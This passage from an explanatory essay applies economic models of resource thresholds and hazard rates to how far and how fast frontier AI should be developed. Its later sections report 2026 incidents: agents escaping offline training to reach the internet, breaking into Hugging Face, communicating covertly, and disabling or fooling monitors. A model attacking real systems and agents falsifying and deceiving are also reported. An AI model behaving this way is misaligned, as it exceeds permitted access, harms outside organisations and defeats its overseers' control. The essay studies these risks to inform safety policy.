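| A known level triggers a catastrophe worse than any gain from crossing | Go up to that level and stop |
| An unknown fixed level triggers it at once | Advance until g = hD, then hold; models already in use are safe |
| Each year brings a risk that rises with capability | Stop where the extra yearly risk outweighs the gain, and go back if already beyond that point |
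| Each year brings a risk of losing everything that nobody can influence | Stop sooner than if there were no danger, since the benefits may never arrive |
| A crossing shows itself only years later | After a fast advance, retreat for a while if the damage grows with capability |
| A good test for the threshold is coming | Stop early and wait for the result |
| Several developers keep their gains but share the loss | Agree on a binding limit, since each would otherwise go too far |

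A risk that nobody can influence is a reason to draw an aquifer down further but to add less AI capability, because the costs of AI come before the benefits. A risk of 1 per cent a year lowers the net gain from the unit in the example above from 4 to 0.3/0.06 − 2 = 3.

Wide uncertainty about the threshold could justify less precaution, but only if the catastrophe would be mild compared with the gains, and it is hard to believe that a permanent loss of control would be.

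### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies a rule like g = hD to human extinction. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that society lets it run, and each year also brings a chance δ of extinction. Society can stop whenever it likes and is then safe. Another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate ≥ δ × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. If δ is 1 per cent, society should continue until v reaches 10. If δ is 2 per cent, the expected loss is already 12 per cent of consumption, and society should never start. The discount rate cancels out because the gain and the loss both last for ever.

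The time v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which measures, as it did for fish, how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table shows the results for a δ of 1 per cent.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A higher γ makes society stop sooner because more consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable. By Jones's formula, with a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so it would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gets a similar result for a risk that builds up as consumption grows. When γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

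Jones finds one important exception. If AI also helped people live longer, much larger risks could be acceptable, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

The risk figures are only illustrations, and economists' estimates of γ lie on both sides of 1. The model therefore can't establish whether anyone should stop. But it shows that people who agree about the danger could still reasonably disagree about whether to accept it.

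### Risk per year and risk per step

Jones's society is safe once it stops. Whether a real society would be safe depends on which of two kinds of risk it faces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from being at a certain level and accumulates for as long as society stays there. For example, a model already in use might escape human control on any day. Step risk comes from moving to a new level, such as by training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody has yet seen.

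State risk is the hazard rate λ(Q) of the earlier models. Step risk corresponds to the threshold hazard h(Q), since people face it once for each new unit of capability. If both are present, the chance of catastrophe per year is λ(Q) + h(Q)q, and the accumulated hazard over a whole climb is

∫ [λ(Q)/q] dQ + ∫ h(Q) dQ.

If nothing else changes in the meantime, slower development raises the chance of catastrophe, because state risk accumulates over time and step risk depends only on how much capability is added. Suppose developers raise capability by 10 units, with a state risk of 1 per cent a year and a step risk of 2 per cent a unit. At one unit a year, the accumulated hazard is 0.10 from state risk plus 0.20 from step risk, which gives a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 22 per cent at two units a year and rises to 33 per cent at half a unit a year.

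In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this into an argument against slowing technology in general. If state risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances. If it falls at some higher level of technology, reaching that level sooner makes survival more likely. They expect it to fall because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. Risk would therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

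The argument assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together, and the paper gives an example in which this assumption fails. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year times A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. The (1 + t)² term represents safety measures that improve over time regardless of A. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 2 per cent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

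The effect of speed on step risk, also called transition risk, depends on how much the yearly risk rises with speed. If doubling the speed exactly doubles the yearly risk, as in Jones's model, speed does not change the total risk. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, slower progress is safer unless a faster pace leads society to take enough extra safety measures. When all the risk is step risk, stopping completely is safest.

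In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that some growth in technology typically minimises the total risk, because risky technologies already exist. This result is about technology as a whole, and it may not hold for AI capability alone. That depends on whether safety research can use extra time.

### Safety knowledge as a second stock

Gan puts this question at the centre of a model. An AI company, or lab, divides its computing power between serving customers, research that raises capability, and safety research. Safety research builds up a second stock, knowledge S, and the hazard rate is

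[λ(Q) + h(Q)q] × e^(−S).

(Gan's symbols for Q, λ and h are F, h and k.) Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk at every later level. During a pause, the state risk continues, but the lab learns how to make further increases in capability safer.

In Gan's scenario, capability runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group supposes that going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Independent risk assessments and government caps would cut that chance to about 40 per cent, and a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan also assumes, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months and that three-quarters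 of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months at full speed.

A regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard rate to 4.9 per cent a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The deadline ensures that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that the rival can't take the lead. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is. Gan's central value, chosen to fit the 40 per cent judgment, is that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later risk.

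Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. That risk is 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it nearly six times. With all its computing power on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the central productivity, so the lab needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the central value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

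Gan then describes a policy that keeps them if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central value. The lab does only safety research for the first year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the full-speed path a year late with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for safety.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research (central value = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year value of services lost |
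|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | 0 |
| Full speed | 0.69 | 88% | 0 |
| A year of safety research, then the retraced path | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| A year of safety research, then the retraced path | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy of this type that keeps both promises | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan compares 8 per cent with 75 per cent, but these figures are based on different productivities. The 88 per cent that follows from Gan's formulas is the fairer comparison for the 8 per cent.

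The loss of 13 per cent of five-year services is also worse than it looks, because customers get nothing for the first 30 months and most of the five-year value comes after that. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling, though a lab without customers might struggle to pay for it. The policy also depends on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than the central value.

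A monthly ceiling of this size does not by itself keep the total risk low. A lab could run a risk of 4.9 per cent a month for 30 months and have a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The policy's total risk is much lower because its monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of the time that capability is rising.

The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. In the scenario, a month's pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level, lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.117. From about month 16 of a full-speed climb, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and the lab has little of the climb left in which to use what it learns. If safety research achieved nothing, holding capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's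 argument implies.

Many forecasters think the danger is much smaller than 75 per cent, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. Gan shows that the required productivity doesn't change if the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger. If the regulator left the ceiling where it was, however, the promises would be far easier to keep. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, productivity would need to be only about 0.21 of the central value to pass Gan's necessary test, instead of 0.57.

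### Rivals who don't slow down

The lab in that model obeys the regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same hazard formula for three labs that compete to finish first. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose one common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

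Each lab counts only its own share of the danger, like the users of Diekert's reservoir. But removing the prize for arriving first would close more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk, even if each lab still ignored the others' losses. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs take 18 months, so the model shows how strong the contest must be to explain that speed, but not that competition must produce it.

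Countries face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and watch each other for secret work. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it would need less than six. In the paper's example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

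### Waiting for news about the danger

Time can also help by revealing whether the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their example, society initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will come. If it is coming, it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. Half of the sectors using the technology when it arrives can't go back to the old one.

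Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The sectors where a disaster would do least damage should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

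Here the stock is the share of the economy that uses the technology. Wider use makes the disaster more harmful but not more likely, as when Liski and Salanié's manager knows that an event is already on its way. The model therefore supports introducing AI gradually, but it is little help in deciding how fast to develop it. In the model, society also learns about the harms at the same rate however little it uses the technology. If people could discover the harms only through use, waiting would be less valuable.

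In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from waiting. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse its decision. It may know more than the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others. The regulator works out the path she would choose with only her own information, then lets the company scale up more slowly than that path but not faster. This limit changes as she learns more.

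Suppose society gains 10 from a technology if it is safe and loses 50 if it isn't, and the regulator sees a 20 per cent chance that it isn't. Scaling it up now would lose society 2 on average, so she forbids it. The company, which gets the full benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm, expects to gain 6, so it would have gone ahead. If better news lowers the regulator's estimate to 5 per cent, scaling up is worth 7 on average and she permits it. A company whose own tests show a 60 per cent chance of harm would still hold back, because it would lose 2 on average.

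Because the company is always more eager than society to advance AI, the regulator has no reason to object when the company goes slower than the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however little it cares about the harm. In the worst case, the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and the result is as good as the regulator's own plan. The regulator also never wants to abandon the policy later, unlike the maxmin planner who stopped halfway.

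The guarantee covers only her doubts about the company. She still has to supply her own probability that the technology is dangerous, and if that probability is wrong, the limit will be wrong too. The theorem gives the form of a good rule, but the level of the limit depends on the same unknowns that affect every other model here.

### Thresholds that companies choose

Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of the wish to buy time for safeguards. These frameworks use "capability thresholds" in a different sense from the economists. A company names an ability in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards. The company chooses the threshold as a point at which to act, without estimating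 where a catastrophe would begin.

In the economists' terms, the trigger is a planned stop in raising capability, where the developer adds protection or gathers information before continuing. It is useful only if it comes before the dangerous level. Suppose that level is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 on a capability scale, and a company sets its trigger at 5. The company then has a 25 per cent chance of crossing the dangerous level before its safeguards begin. A lower trigger would reduce that chance but bring forward the cost of the safeguards.

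## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A trigger for stopping development is of little use if a company can't tell when it has reached the trigger, or if the danger keeps growing while development is stopped. The resource models assume that these problems and several others don't arise. Some of these assumptions fit an aquifer fairly well but fit AI badly, though not all the earlier results depend on them.

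### A pause that worked as a stopping point

The comparison partly holds, since AI companies sometimes stop, look for danger and then continue. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) got onto the internet during a training run that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and searched its defences for others, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

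OpenAI had resumed training these models by late October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found further routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

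In the worked example's terms, OpenAI held the stock constant and ran a survey, and it found problems it could fix. Staged releases work similarly. OpenAI and Anthropic give some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so faults can appear while few people are using the model.

But OpenAI paused because something had gone wrong. The pause didn't depend on a model reaching a capability level named in advance, like those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The condition for resuming concerned the barriers around the models, so OpenAI didn't have to show that the next level of capability would be safe.

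### What capability tests miss

The manager of an aquifer can lower a gauge into a well, but an AI company has to infer a model's capability from tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its earlier tests hadn't caught. According to OpenAI, previous models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

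Anthropic had a similar surprise with Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. A misconfiguration had connected a security exercise to the internet, and the model attacked real systems during the exercise. Anthropic reports that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. It has since added such a test, but regards building tests that represent real use as an unsolved research problem.

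Testing agents one at a time can also miss what a group can do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart during a security test in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained small-scale falsifications by the agents.

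A single number for capability also does not distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A newer model may therefore be less dangerous than an older one, at least in this respect.

As shown earlier, if the threshold is fixed and a crossing is immediately apparent, the models already in use are safe whatever their test scores. But a developer needs the scores to judge how far the next model will go. In the worked example, suppose the tests are equally likely to be accurate or to show only two-thirds of the true stock, and the manager can't tell which. She should then stop at a reading of 4.9 instead of 6.34. If the tests might instead overstate the stock by half, she could continue to a reading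 of 7.4.

Tests had missed all the failures above, which favours more caution. But this evidence is somewhat one-sided, because a test that overstates the danger causes no incident to report.

### How long discovery took

None of the 2026 incidents was a permanent loss of control, but they show how quickly a company notices when its models have accessed something they shouldn't have.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet during training. A team noticed some of this in late May. After an outage in early July, security staff repaired the affected system, but those leading the response didn't know that agents had been using it to communicate. OpenAI restarted its tests, and by 11 July the agents were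 inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert and four days before OpenAI made the connection.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It could reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August in a set of records that the search had missed.

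OpenAI was much faster in September. Its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers 3 minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

| Incident | Start | When the company understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet in training | 26 May | 19 July | Nearly 8 weeks |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
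| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |
| OpenAI agent reaches a chatbot in training | 20 September | 20 September | About 18 minutes |

The public may learn about an incident later than the company does. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another case, in which a model turned a wiki page into a message board for agents and OpenAI disclosed it only weeks later.

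The September figure may not be typical either. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that models could disable or fool it. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the exercise as a simulation.

When problems take a long time to discover, a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its latest model has already caused a serious problem. If discovery takes a week on average, a month without bad news lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If discovery takes three months on average, the chance is still 7.4 per cent.

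In Liski and Salanié's model, it was optimal to hold back under such a legacy when the damage grew enough with the stock. That case seems to fit AI better, since a stronger model can reach more systems. The company should therefore be more cautious until it has searched its records. A company can also pay to shorten the delay. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

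### Standing still while use continues

During the September pause, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran as usual. That was harmless if the danger comes only from reaching new levels. But new situations keep arising while an existing model is in use, and people keep finding new ways to use it, so even a complete halt to training would leave the yearly risk that Gan includes in the formula for AI.

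The stock of capability can also rise after a developer stops training, because a model can do more with better tools, more time or other agents to work with. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that most of the trouble came from agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning on their tasks.

In the worked example, suppose tools built after training will eventually add 2 units to the stock. A manager who wants to end up at 6.34 should stop training at 4.34. If she waits until the trained model reaches 6.34, the tools will raise the stock to 8.34.

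Rivals can also make pausing less useful. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the July incident soon. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down.

Without this assumption, the equilibrium interval disappears, and a developer can no longer conclude that a level is safe just because nothing has happened there yet. The hazard-rate rule still works because it already accounts for continuing danger. Dropping the assumption favors more caution in choosing where to stop training, but it doesn't settle whether to pause, because each month of a pause carries some risk and is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to make later steps safer.

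### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw or abandon a model as long as it alone runs the model. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and it abandoned the September training run instead of restarting it. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how a model behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall the copies.

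Copies can spread quickly. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model put a harmful software package online for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it in that time.

The stopping rule for an unknown threshold still applies to AI, because a manager facing a fixed threshold never has to retreat for safety. The advice to retreat no longer applies, whether it was based on a hazard rate that rises with the stock or on a recent step that might have triggered a regime shift.

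Losing the option to withdraw a technology matters most before its release. In the earlier example of a technology with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, society lost 2 on average if the company released it. If the company could withdraw it after a tenth of the harm, society would gain 7 on average.

This is a strong reason to be more cautious about publishing weights, and a weaker one to be more cautious about training a model or offering it through the company's own servers. Once equally capable weights are public, though, another developer prevents less harm by holding back a similar model.

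### A threshold that moves

The manager of a coastal aquifer can do little to change the water level at which seawater enters it, but the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous depends partly on how well people can control the AI. Safety research may raise that level, while giving models access to more systems may lower it, because a less capable model could then cause a disaster.

Suppose safety research raises the unknown threshold by 1 unit a year. A manager who starts at zero can raise the stock by up to 1 unit a year without crossing the threshold. She reaches the no-event target of 10 after ten years, and at a 5 per cent discount rate her gain is worth about 43 today. With a fixed threshold, her best plan gave an expected gain of 21.7 and a 32 per cent chance of disaster.

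If wider access lowers the threshold by 1 unit a year, a manager who has stopped at 6.34 faces a 7.3 per cent chance that the threshold falls below her stock in the next year. To stay safe, she would have to reduce it by a unit every year.

There is little evidence on which of these movements is faster. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but he gives no number that a regulator could use. Anthropic's newer models behaved better, which is mildly encouraging. However, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so Anthropic is careful about applying the result to the real world.

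A moving threshold therefore has no clear implication for how far the manager should go in the end, but it does change the value of waiting. In the fixed-threshold model, the manager gained nothing by waiting. When the threshold moves, waiting can make the next step safer or make the present level dangerous.

### Jumps and the danger of speed

The rule g = hD assumes that the manager can advance in small steps and stop as soon as the next one isn't worth its risk. But a new AI model may be much more capable than the last one, and its developer may not know how much more until training is over.

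Suppose the manager in the worked example has to move in a single jump, learns only at the end whether she has crossed the threshold, and gets no benefit from a jump that crosses it. Her best jump is 4.5 units, with an expected gain of 15.8 instead of 21.7. If the only jump available were 8 units, she would take it and go beyond 6.34, but her expected gain would be 8.8. She would refuse any jump larger than 10. Jumps always lower the value of continuing, but they can lead to a higher or lower final stock.

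Developers can make the jumps smaller. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during one training run, so closer monitoring could have given it a reason to stop partway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

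The speed of an advance may also be dangerous in itself. In rate-induced tipping, a system tips because conditions change faster than it can adjust, even though it would survive the same change if it happened slowly. An example is the simulated Atlantic circulation that survived slow warming but not fast warming.

For AI, the slow part could be society's safeguards. Suppose they lag behind capability and catch up at a yearly rate equal to half the gap. If capability rises steadily, the gap settles at twice the yearly increase. Suppose also that a catastrophe happens when the gap reaches 3.

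| Increase in capability per year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | The gap never exceeds 2, so there is no catastrophe at any level |
| 2 units | Catastrophe after 2.8 years, at a capability of 5.5 |
| 3 units | Catastrophe after 1.4 years, at a capability of 4.2 |

The apparent threshold here is lower when developers go faster, and no level of capability is dangerous in itself. A single jump of 3.5 units would cause the catastrophe immediately, even if developers waited five years before the next jump.

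It is unknown whether AI is subject to rate-induced tipping, in which changing too fast can itself trigger a shift. Anthropic supports slower development because it thinks alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities. Gan's model leaves out rate-induced tipping, since the danger of a step in the model depends on its size, not its speed. If rate-induced tipping is possible, it is a reason to advance more slowly and in smaller steps, but not to stop at a lower level.

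### More than one manager

By August 2026, the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter about "pacing" development, but Axios points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In late September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

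A single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two slow only part of the way. Cutting the share of computing power that goes into capability research from 50 to 25 per cent delays the final level only from 18 months to 22.1, because a slower developer reaches each stage later, when it has more computing power.

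Gan's model also provides an argument for openness. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead of the others, and they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. This is a poor argument for publishing weights today, because real releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can use them too. But it is a reason to doubt that openness always speeds up a race.

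Even a single company doesn't always act as one manager. At OpenAI, the leaders of the July response didn't know about signs of trouble that others there had seen in May.

The single manager's rule still describes what the developers should agree on, as it did for Diekert's users. Having several managers is a reason for the group to be more cautious and to adopt a limit that binds all of them. It is unclear whether one company acting alone should be more cautious, because its restraint removes some danger but may give more of the lead to a less careful rival.

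### Unlimited damage and missing records

The rule g = hD needs a figure for the damage. If the loss of humanity's future counts as infinite and standing still is perfectly safe, no risky step is worthwhile. If standing still also carries some risk, every plan has an infinite expected loss and the rule can't rank them. Society could still choose the plan with the lowest chance of catastrophe, which may involve moving faster, as in the earlier example where raising capability more quickly reduced the total risk.

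When the possible loss is very large but finite, it is hard to show from experience that a step is safe enough to take. If the loss in the worked example were 10,000 instead of 50, the first unit would be worth taking only if its chance of causing the catastrophe were below 0.1 per cent. To establish this with 95 per cent confidence, the manager would need about 3,000 comparable steps without a catastrophe. AI developers have taken far fewer, and each step leads to a level that nobody has tried.

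Lake Mendota has decades of records, but the figures for AI come from judgment and differ widely. Gan says the inputs to the racing model are a scenario, not estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

The 2026 incidents do provide some data about smaller failures. Anthropic's first search found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model broke into real systems. That rate can't show how often a far worse failure would happen. METR found that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their instructions, but outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of early 2026, but it is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

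Poor data leaves wide uncertainty about a threshold, which can justify either more caution or less. But when the possible loss is as large as a permanent loss of control, a developer who can't tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000 should be more cautious.
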